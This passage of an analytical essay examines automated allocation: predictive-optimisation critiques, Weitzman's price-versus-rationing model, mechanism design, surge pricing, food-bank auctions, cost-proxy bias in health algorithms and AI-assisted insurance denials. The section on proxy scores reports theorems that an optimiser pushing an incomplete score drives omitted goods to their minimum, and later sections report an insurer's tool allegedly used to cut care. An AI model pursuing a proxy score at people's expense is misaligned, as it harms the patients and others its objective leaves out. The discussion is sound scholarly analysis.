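One popular test of fairness, *predictive parity*, requires the people hired from different groups to be equally productive on average. Suppose every applicant is either productive or not, and a hiring program can tell perfectly which. It hires all the productive applicants and nobody else. Everyone hired is then productive, so the program passes the test even if it hires 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other because the second group went to worse schools. Tests like this cannot show whether profit was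 the right objective because, as Kasy concludes, they essentially define discrimination as a departure from profit maximisation.

Kasy doubts that ethical managers or engineers can change much, since a company that must make a profit will adopt only ethics compatible with doing so. Friedman started from a similar view of the firm and concluded that managers should leave social aims to legislators. Kasy has less trust in minimal regulation. He wants strikes, boycotts, journalism, lawsuits and legislation to change what is profitable. He also wants democratic control over the objectives that automated systems optimise, and over the data and computing power they use.

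Robodebt is awkward for this view, because ministers in an elected government were responsible for it. Kasy can answer that democratic control means more to him than national elections, and that the people a system affects most should have a particular say in it. Welfare recipients had no such say over income averaging. But a body that represented them would also have to weigh their interests against those of taxpayers, so the disagreement about weights would continue within that body. Kasy would also let an optimiser run if the right people chose its objective, so his argument is not really against optimisers.

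### Predictions about individuals

Wang and her co-authors object to what they call *predictive optimization*, regardless of who controls it. The term means using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit the applicants with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count as predictive optimization, and neither does training a model to imitate admissions officers.

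Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important ones, including programs for bail, child protection, hiring and credit. They tested each against seven objections, including the lack of contestability and the objection that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. For example, one model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. Their risk was low because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed less care would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

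Some outcomes are also very hard to predict. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Accuracy can fall sharply when a program is used in a new setting. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, but an independent study in 2021 found a score of 0.63.

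They found evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases and concluded that such programs are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to prove a system harmless before anyone uses it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. For 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, it comes from a closely related system or from the researchers' own analysis, partly because companies disclose so little. The researchers also accept that the standard should vary. An advertisement for a cheap holiday needs much less justification than a decision to keep someone in jail, which causes serious harm and leaves the defendant no alternative.

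Their alternatives include published categories, such as an age above which everyone qualifies for a vaccine, and *partial lotteries*, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also want institutions to make the good less scarce where possible, which again raises Calabresi and Bobbitt's question about how many machines to buy.

### What it costs to refuse

The usual alternative to a program is a person, and people have a poor record. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. The members of the Seattle committee seemed accountable and deliberated in good faith, but they still counted churchgoing in a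 candidate's favour.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated New York bail decisions using a program that ranked defendants by risk. They estimated that the program could have reduced crime, including failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any more crime. These are simulations, and Wang's objections apply to them, including that courts might do better by helping defendants turn up. But even if the true benefit were a quarter as large, refusing it would leave many people in jail for no good reason.

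A written objective is also easier to examine than a judge's mind. Investigators can run a program on 10,000 applications, change only the names and see whether the decisions change. Wang and her colleagues acknowledge that formal systems make discrimination more visible, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. But investigators need access to the system, and someone must have the power to act on what they find. The income averaging scheme ran for years even though its flaw was easy to explain.

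Where speed matters, refusing to let an optimiser decide can lead to more deaths. In a hypothetical city with 200 cardiac arrests a year, a program that assigns ambulances would reach 20 more patients in time than human dispatchers do. If arriving in time raises the chance of survival from 5 to 15 per cent, the program would save two lives a year. It would be hard to justify keeping human dispatchers to the families of the two people who died as a result.

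Many institutions compromise by letting the program recommend and a person decide. This works only if the person has the time and authority to disagree. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, as doctors at some insurers have reportedly done with denials of coverage, is mostly signing them without reviewing them.

The clinic could instead draw lots when patients would benefit almost equally and follow the ranking when the difference is large. If it had drawn lots between Patient C and her rival, the expected loss would have been half a percentage point, or one extra death in every 200 such draws, assuming the program's estimates are accurate to a single point. C would have had the same chance as her rival, and the staff could have explained the decision to her daughter in a sentence. A draw between Patient B, whose risk the dose cuts by 70 points, and someone whose risk it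 cuts by 10 would lose 30 points on average, or nearly one extra death in every three draws.

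## Does willingness to pay show who needs a thing most?

The clinic could compare its patients because it had an estimate of how much the dose would help each one. Most allocators know far less. A government sharing out scarce heating fuel can't measure how badly each household needs it, and asking wouldn't help, because everyone would claim to need it badly. The government could let the price rise until demand matches supply, or it could give every household the same ration. Defenders of prices expect the fuel to go to the people who need it most, since they will pay more, while critics expect it to go to the people with the most money.

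Both are partly right, according to Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective?* Weitzman built a simple model to find out which effect is stronger for a given good.

### Weitzman's model

Each person buys an amount x at price p:

x = A − Bλp + ε

A and B are the same for everybody. The letter ε stands for need, which averages zero and which Weitzman measures by how much more or less a person buys than other people with the same income. The letter λ is the marginal utility of money, as in Negishi's weights, scaled to average 1. It is higher for poorer people, so a price of $10 deters someone with a λ of 1.5 as much as $15 would deter the average person.

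Weitzman defines the ideal allocation as what people would buy if they all had the same income. Each person would then get the average supply plus their own ε. He measures the loss from any other allocation as the average squared gap between what each person gets and what they would get under the ideal.

Equal rations ignore need, so each person's gap is ε and the loss is the variance of ε. Under a market price, purchases respond fully to need, so ε cancels out and leaves a gap of Bp(1 − λ), which depends only on income. Prices therefore do better when

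Var(ε) > B²p² × Var(λ).

The left side is large when needs differ widely, and the right side is large when incomes are unequal.

Suppose two towns each have 10 units of a scarce good per household, and the market price is $10 (with A = 20 and B = 1). In the first town the good is firewood. Half the houses are draughty, but incomes are fairly equal, with a λ of 0.8 for the richer half and 1.2 for the poorer half. In the second town the good is bread. Appetites hardly differ, but λ is 0.5 for the richer half and 1.5 for the poorer half. In each town, the four combinations of need and income are equally common.

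| Household | Ideal | Market purchase | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewood: draughty house, richer | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Firewood: draughty house, poorer | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Firewood: snug house, richer | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Firewood: snug house, poorer | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Bread: big appetite, richer | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| Bread: big appetite, poorer | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Bread: small appetite, richer | 9 | 14 | 10 |
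| Bread: small appetite, poorer | 9 | 4 | 10 |

The market leaves every household 2 bundles of firewood away from its ideal, while rationing leaves it 4 away. The loss is the square of that distance, so the market does better, with a loss of 4 against 16. For bread, the market is off by 5 loaves and rationing by 1, so rationing does much better, with a loss of 1 against 25.

Market purchases run from 4 to 16 in both towns, so the towns are hard to tell apart by quantities alone. They differ in how much purchases vary among households with the same income. Weitzman shows that prices do better if this variance is more than half the variance in the whole population. It is 16 out of 20 for firewood and 1 out of 26 for bread.

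The price also appears in the income term, so when a worsening shortage raises the price, a given amount of inequality does more harm and rationing becomes more attractive relative to market pricing. This weakens the case for relying on prices in an emergency.

Weitzman admits that the model leaves out a great deal. Supply is fixed, so a higher price never brings more firewood to town. The model also leaves out where buyers' money goes, although he warns that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", because the money could help flood victims or enrich a billionaire. It assumes that needs are unrelated to income. If poor people are sicker than rich people but still buy less medicine, the test based on purchases makes prices look better than they are. Squaring the gaps treats a surplus loaf as just as bad as a missing one, which is clearly wrong for people close to starvation.

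Weitzman also considers letting people sell their rations. A poor household that sells half its bread must prefer the money, so both buyer and seller are better off with a tradable ration than a fixed one. But the bread may then go back to the rich. Someone who cares about welfare in general should accept that, while someone who thinks everyone should have bread, as Walzer might, has a reason to forbid the sale.

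### When a designer should ration

A single price and an equal ration are the two simplest rules. Piotr Dworczak, Scott Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour have looked for better ones using *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that works out which rules give the best results when people have private information. In their model, a designer chooses rules to maximise people's gains multiplied by welfare weights. The designer cannot see any individual's weight, but can see what people choose and may know from statistics that people who bid little tend to be poor.

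A city with ten flats could use this knowledge. In an invented example, five applicants would pay up to $1,000 a month, five up to $500 and ten up to $300. The highest rent that fills every flat is $500, which leaves the ten poorest applicants with nothing. The city could instead let applicants choose between a guaranteed flat for $600 a month and free entry to a draw for the remaining flats. The five who would pay up to $1,000 prefer the guaranteed flat. The other fifteen each have a one-in-three chance of getting one of the five flats left.

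Compared with the $500 rent, the draw costs the city $2,000 a month and the top five applicants a combined $500. The fifteen who enter gain a combined $1,833 or so. If every dollar counts equally, the draw is worse by $667 a month. If a dollar to one of the fifteen counts more than about 1.4 times as much as a dollar to the city or the top five, the draw is better. The city doesn't need to check anyone's income, because the richest applicants choose the guaranteed option instead of entering the draw.

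How unequal people must be for rationing to help depends on how their bids are distributed. In the simplest case in Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design*, bids are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A single price is then best unless people who bid some particular amount have an expected welfare weight more than twice the average. Even then, whether rationing helps depends on the cost of supply.

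The best single price often differs from the market price. Suppose the maximum bid is $1,000, the good costs $400 to make, and a dollar counts half as much for buyers as for the average person. Dworczak's formula gives a price of $600. The $200 above cost works as a tax on buyers, and the whole population shares the proceeds.

In some markets, the sellers are poorer than the buyers. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) finds that in such markets the designer should charge buyers more than sellers receive and pay the difference to the sellers as a lump sum. Price controls can be better still when sellers also differ greatly from one another and their choices reveal those differences. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute explains that sellers who are desperate for cash accept very little, which lowers the market price. An earlier draft (Dworczak,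 Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) mentions Iran's legal kidney market, where the government sets a minimum price partly out of concern for donors.

The designer can often observe a trait, such as whether someone's income is below a threshold, which Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) call a *label*. Their paper, *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, shows that it is best to give some of the good away within a labelled group if everyone in the group is willing to pay something for it and a dollar to the group is worth more than a dollar of revenue. Giving it free to the whole group is best only under stricter conditions. In one case, where everyone in the group has equal weight and bids range evenly from zero to a maximum, a dollar to the group must be worth at least twice a dollar of revenue. If the lowest bid is half the highest, the ratio falls to four-thirds, because the designer loses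 less by ignoring differences between bids.

They think American food stamps nearly meet these conditions, since the recipients are all fairly poor and everyone needs food. Public housing usually doesn't, because in some countries a third of households qualify and their means vary widely. For housing, they prefer to allocate the most basic homes by lottery at a low price and charge more for better ones. If the government can send cash to everyone in the group, giving the good free to all of them is never best, which supports Kaplow and Shavell's preference for transfers.

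Akbarpour and colleagues expect ordinary prices to be best for most goods, even for a designer who cares a lot about the poor, because what people pay for cheap, everyday things mostly depends on their tastes. Prices also become more useful as labels, such as income data, improve. Among people known to be equally poor, differences in bids come mainly from need or taste. An automated allocator with good income data could therefore give poor households money or a discount and still use bids to decide which of them get the good.

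For all of this, the designer must know how strongly bids and welfare weights are correlated in the population. A survey can help by showing how much of the difference in bids comes from income. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026) also uses weights that fall as willingness to pay rises, and assumes that low bids largely reflect a lack of money. This assumption is plausible for surgery and rent, but much less so for concert tickets.

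### When prices can move and when they can't

The best-known automated price is probably Uber's surge pricing. When riders in an area outnumber drivers, a program multiplies the normal fare until demand and supply roughly match. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes two nights in New York. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, a professor at the University of Chicago, had access to Uber's data but took no payment from the company.

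On 21 March 2015, a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden ended, and the number of people opening the Uber app nearby rose to four times its earlier level. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times normal, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a trip barely changed. Early on New Year's Day 2015, a fault switched surge pricing off across the city for 26 minutes. Fares dropped from 2.7 times normal to the standard rate, waits rose to 8 minutes, and many more requests went unmet. On Uber's website, the abstract of the paper on these two events gives the unmet share as 25 per cent, but according to the paper, most riders were left without a ride.

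The outage is good evidence that a fixed fare leaves people stranded. It is better evidence than the concert because it happened more or less at random, on a night when demand was already high. But the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working. Hall and colleagues concede that drivers near the concert may have come for the crowd rather than the higher fares.

Neither night's data show that the rides went to the people who needed them most. Hall and colleagues judge outcomes by total surplus, and they assume that people who closed the app after seeing the fare had better alternatives. Some surely did, such as those who could take the subway. But a cleaner with no other way home might have closed the app because she couldn't afford the fare, and she would look the same in the data as someone who took the subway.

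Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, gets closer to an answer by estimating the effects on riders at different incomes. Surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue, compared with a flat fare set by Uber. Riders gain 3.57 per cent, while drivers lose 0.98 per cent and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50 per cent. Riders at every income level benefit. Among drivers, those who work long hours lose most, especially women.

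Castillo's 2020 draft explains why surge pricing need not hurt poorer riders. It uses about half a million trips in Houston from the spring of 2017, when Uber had no competitor there. A flat fare has to be fairly high all the time, because a low one leads to a damaging shortage of drivers at busy moments. Surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average and shortens waits. Poorer riders can therefore gain from the system even if richer riders outbid them on a particular night. Castillo estimated income from the neighbourhood where each rider seemed to live, so the estimate could be wrong for a poor rider in a rich area. The results also concern taxi rides, which people can usually postpone or replace.

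The American gasoline shortage of 1974 shows what can happen when prices can't move. National supply was about 9 per cent short. In February, stations in some states ran dry or limited sales, while other states had no rationing. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (2026) estimates that sending fuel to the wrong places cost at least about as much as the shortage, and perhaps nine times as much. Those costs are again based on willingness to pay, but it is hard to think of any measure of need by which drivers in one state deserved all the fuel they wanted and drivers in another deserved none.

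These are failures of a fixed price rather than of equal rations, and rations have done better in some settings. Ration shops in India sell each household a limited amount of certain staples at a fixed low price. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* finds that, compared with an equal cash payment to everyone, the shops raise welfare for three of the four goods they sell, because they help the poor and protect them from price jumps. The gain disappears if corruption and administration take more than 6 per cent of the money.

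### The Bengal famine

Prices are least reliable as a measure of need during a famine, when everybody needs food and some people have almost nothing to pay with. The 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India, killed between two and three million people. The official inquiry blamed mainly a shortage of rice, but the economist Amartya Sen disagreed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He estimated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine.

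Sen's explanation is that millions of people lost the means to buy food. He used the term *entitlement* for the goods a person can lawfully obtain by growing them, buying them, working for them or receiving them as a benefit. Military spending and panic buying drove up prices, and the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. A labourer whose daily wage bought three kilograms of rice in December could buy little more than one in August if the wage stayed the same. Farm labourers, fishermen and craftsmen were among the worst hit. Sharecroppers, whose income came in rice, did better, and the authorities arranged cheap food for many workers in Calcutta.

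On this account, prices worked as Hayek said they would, responding to new demand and moving rice towards the people who would pay more for it. But they did not reflect the hunger of people who had nothing to pay with. The redistributive models have the same weakness in the extreme case. Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone with no income would bid zero, and that their model would then assign no value to giving that person anything, however high the welfare weight.

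Several critics think Sen underestimated the shortage. In *The Causes of Famine* (1986), Peter Bowbrick argued that the production figures were too unreliable to support Sen's conclusion and that the real shortfall was large. Mark Tauger, a historian, pointed out in 2003 that the figures came from forecasts rather than measured harvests. Records from rice research stations showed that a fungal disease had severely damaged many varieties in 1942. A cyclone had also hit the coast that autumn, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, but that the authorities could have covered it if the war had not taken priority.

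The critics are probably right that food was scarcer than Sen believed, since the crop disease is hard to dismiss and the official figures were unreliable. The remedy depends on whether there is enough rice. If there is, giving the labourers money lets them buy it. If there isn't, the money pushes the price up further and somebody else goes hungry, unless the higher price brings in rice from elsewhere. If it doesn't, the government has to import food or ration it.

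But the dispute is about how much rice there was, and there is little disagreement about who went without it. The rural poor starved in either case, though they needed food at least as much as people in Calcutta did. As in the bread example, people had similar needs but different incomes, so whether they could buy food at the market price depended almost entirely on how much money they had.

### An auction with equal means

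Food banks in the United States are a rare example of how prices work when wealth doesn't distort them. Feeding America, a charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, which pass it on to local pantries. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to whichever food bank had received the least food relative to its need. It counted every pound of food the same, so it might offer more potatoes to a food bank that already had a warehouse full of them and badly wanted pasta.

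Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement and described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Feeding America gives each food bank an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. Food banks bid shares for truckloads in sealed auctions, and the highest bidder wins. The shares winners spend go back to all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.

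Some staff disliked the idea at first, and one food bank director told the designers that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. But food banks soon chose very different food from what the old system had assigned them. Those that already received plenty of fresh produce from local donors saved their shares for food that keeps, while others took large amounts of cheap produce. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that the change raised the value of the food by about 21 per cent. He was assessing a system he had helped to create, and the estimate relies on a model to interpret the bids, since no group of food banks stayed on the old system for comparison.

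Shares bring the variance of λ in Weitzman's model close to zero relative to need, so the income term nearly vanishes and the price keeps its advantage in identifying who wants what. This suggests that Hayek was right about local knowledge, since no central office knew which warehouse was full of potatoes. It also suggests that much of the objection to willingness to pay is an objection to unequal budgets.

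The bidders, however, are organisations that bid repeatedly, and a food bank that spends heavily on cereal today has fewer shares tomorrow, so its bid is a fairly reliable sign of how much it needs the cereal. A clinic that gave each patient 100 tokens to bid on a single lifesaving dose would learn little, because anyone who thought they might die would bid all 100. The auction also doesn't measure the need that determines each food bank's budget. Feeding America has to estimate that separately, and if it underestimates the poverty in a region, that region's food bank will lose auctions because it has too few shares, just as poor people lose auctions because they have too little money.

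### What to measure

Much of the disagreement about a particular good concerns facts that someone could collect. The first step is Weitzman's comparison of purchases within and across income groups. If purchases of heating fuel have a variance of 100 in the whole population and 70 among households with the same income, prices probably allocate fuel mainly by need. If the variance among households with the same income is only 30, prices probably allocate it mainly by income, and an equal ration would do better. A seller's records are a poor basis for this comparison because they omit everyone who bought nothing, so a program trained only on past sales would have the least information about the people whom prices had excluded.

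Weitzman also defines need simply as what people with equal incomes would buy. For a medicine or a food, researchers can check this against evidence from outside the market, such as a diagnosis or a child's weight. If sicker patients don't bid more than healthier ones with the same income, perhaps because they don't understand their condition, prices won't show who needs treatment most, even in an equal society.

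The designer then needs to know how much extra supply a higher price brings. Uber's outage helped show this because it changed the fare while demand stayed high. A ride-hailing company or a fuel distributor could learn the same thing by deliberately varying prices in a few areas. If supply hardly responds, as with donated kidneys in most countries, a higher price mostly changes who gets the good. The designer also needs to measure the drawbacks of rationing, including the share of goods that officials lose or steal, which was the deciding factor for India's ration shops.

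Finally, any assessment has to account for where the revenue goes. A city that sells flats at the market price and gives the money to the families who were outbid may help them more than a lottery would. If it spends the money on something else, those families get neither a flat nor cash.

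## What a cost target does to patients

Every workable objective leaves something out, because some things are hard to measure and others never occur to the designer. For example, a city that judged its housing program only by the rent it collected would never learn what happened to the families it turned away. How an optimiser affects the things left out is partly a mathematical question.

### When the score leaves something out

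Suppose a hospital ward has up to 10 hours of staff time a day for treating patients (*a* hours) and checking on them after they go home (*b* hours). The patients' welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour on a task helps less than the hour before it. A scheduling program divides up the time, and the hospital scores the program only on *a*, because treatments produce billing records and follow-up calls don't. The ward starts with two hours on each task and six hours idle.

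| | Treatment (a) | Follow-up (b) | Score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Idle time used up | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Highest welfare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At first the program fills idle hours with treatment, which helps patients a lot. Once those hours are full, it can raise the score only by taking time from follow-up, and every minute it takes leaves patients worse off.

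Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of every attribute of the world, limited resources force trade-offs, and the score covers only some of the attributes. The optimiser can use any method that eventually pushes the score as high as possible. Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on any outcome, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the ward's program allocated nine hours to treatment and one to follow-up. Moving a few minutes from follow-up to treatment would raise the score, so the program would not settle there.

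That outcome is not always a disaster, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Welfare eventually falls below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and the affordable states above each level of welfare form a *compact* set. Roughly, compactness means that continuing to change the world in one direction eventually either exhausts the available resources or lowers welfare below that level. The theorem does not apply to the ward because neither its hours nor its patients' welfare can go below zero.

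In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks the compactness condition misses the point. Neth notes that it rules out any measure of welfare with a lower limit, although a bad score can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off than at the start. The ward starts at 2.83 and finishes at 3.16, which is better.

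Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best attainable state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. The ward meets this condition because its best schedule includes five hours of follow-up, so a program that maximises the score must miss that schedule. *Actual Balance* holds if the present state is better than every state in which a particular omitted attribute is at its minimum. The ward fails this test when it starts with two hours on each task, so the program can still help patients. If it had started with three hours on each, its welfare would have been 3.46, and the program would have left patients worse off than no program. Whether a crude target helps or harms patients therefore depends on how well the ward was run before.

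Leaving an attribute out of the score sometimes does no damage. If an hour of treatment were always worth twice as much as an hour of follow-up, the ward should spend all its time on treatment, and the score would lead it to do so. The theorems also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how quickly it gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the attributes the score omits at their present level, which works like a side constraint. With follow-up fixed at two hours, the program stops at a welfare of 4.24. The other is for people to keep revising the score. Once treatment has eight hours and follow-up two, an extra hour of follow-up does roughly twice as much good as an extra hour of treatment, so the hospital should add follow-up to the score. Neth objects that designers usually omit attributes because they can't measure them. A more modest remedy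 is to stop the program when things get worse, but this still depends on someone noticing the decline.

### Cost as a measure of sickness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that health systems use to choose who gets this help. The program predicts how much each patient's care will cost and gives the highest scores to those with the highest predicted costs. It reaches 70 million patients a year, according to the slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

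Obermeyer and colleagues used records from a large teaching hospital to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score, based on diagnoses and test results such as blood pressure. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic conditions than white patients. In a simulation that gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones, the Black share of patients getting extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

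The program predicted costs accurately. Suppose two women have the same diabetes and heart disease. One sees her doctors every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. A program that predicts both figures perfectly will offer the nurse to the first woman. On average, the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients.

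The researchers and the program's manufacturer changed the *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict, from cost to a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, which strongly supports the view that designers should keep the optimiser and change its objective. But the new label is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so counting diagnosed conditions may also understate how ill they are.

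The case fits the theorems only loosely, because the program did not reduce anything over time. The gap existed from the first day, since cost was a poor guide to sickness among people with unequal access to care. Predicted cost was a poor target only if the aim was to help the sickest, and would have been reasonable for an insurer that wanted to find the patients on whom it might save most.

After the study appeared, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to respond to the findings. A 2024 federal rule prohibited health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. It also required them to look for tools that use race and similar traits as inputs. The program in the study did not use race as an input, so a provider's search could have missed it.

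### nH Predict and the length of a stay

An allocator with a cost target can gain directly by giving less care. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. About half its members choose a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it saves by covering fewer days in a nursing home.

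Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care. The tool, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurers, summarises the case.

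UnitedHealth has denied since 2023 that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says that the tool helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

A good prediction can do harm when managers turn it into a target. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose the tool predicts 20 days for each of three patients, who turn out to need 12, 18 and 30. The prediction is right on average, but if staff apply the target to each patient, the third goes home ten days too soon. If they applied it to the average stay, all three could stay as long as they needed, but only because their needs happen to average 20 days.

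The claim that the tool has a "90 per cent error rate" comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Even if both figures are right, the 90 per cent covers only the very few denials that were contested.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives better figures. *Prior authorization* means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. The report covers requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, at 19 companies with 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. The companies refused 12 per cent of requests, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission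 denials* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals.

Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers refused about 120. They heard appeals on about 22 of those refusals and reversed all but one. Nobody reviewed the other 98 on appeal. If each reversal corrected a mistake, between about 17 and 99 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, depending on how many of those 98 were. Some reversals probably followed new paperwork, though, so the true share could be below 17 per cent. The inspector general concluded only that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, which the figures support.

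UnitedHealth's figures are worse than the average. It reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. NaviHealth, which also works for other insurers, refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals, more than insurers did themselves or through other contractors. Across the industry, appeals for these two kinds of care succeeded less often than those for nursing facilities, in 36 and 43 per cent of cases respectively, according to Healthcare Dive. These figures don't directly test the allegation about Lokken, because the inspector general counted refusals to admit patients, while UnitedHealthcare approved his admission and then ended his cover.

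A US Senate subcommittee also investigated the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In October 2024 its majority staff reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but the company changed several things in those years, and a higher denial rate doesn't show which denials were wrong.

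No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In February 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. These claims rest on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial* explains. A ruling for either side could therefore leave open whether the medical decisions were sound.

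In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it built the tool, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). In October the plaintiffs were still preparing to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members.

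### Paying companies to refuse

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

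CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases a company's payment for refusing a request on the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, the company's percentage share and an adjustment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. The company gets nothing if it later reverses the refusal or the refusal is overturned on appeal, and it gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits a selection of decisions.

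These safeguards make the scheme much better than a simple bounty on refusals, but they depend on somebody contesting or auditing the decision. As an invented example, suppose a company gets $150 for each refusal that stands, and it wrongly refuses 100 injections. If doctors overturn 18 of the refusals, the company earns $12,300 from the other 82, minus the cost of handling the disputes. It would have earned no savings payment by approving all 100, so it profits from the wrong refusals unless audits and quality scores cost it more than it earned. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

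CMS has a serious case for trying to reduce unnecessary care. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that when CMS invited companies to apply, it cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25 per cent of American health spending. A needless injection or operation also exposes a patient to risk, so refusing one can benefit the patient as well as the budget. The law authorises such trials to lower spending while preserving or improving the quality of care, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

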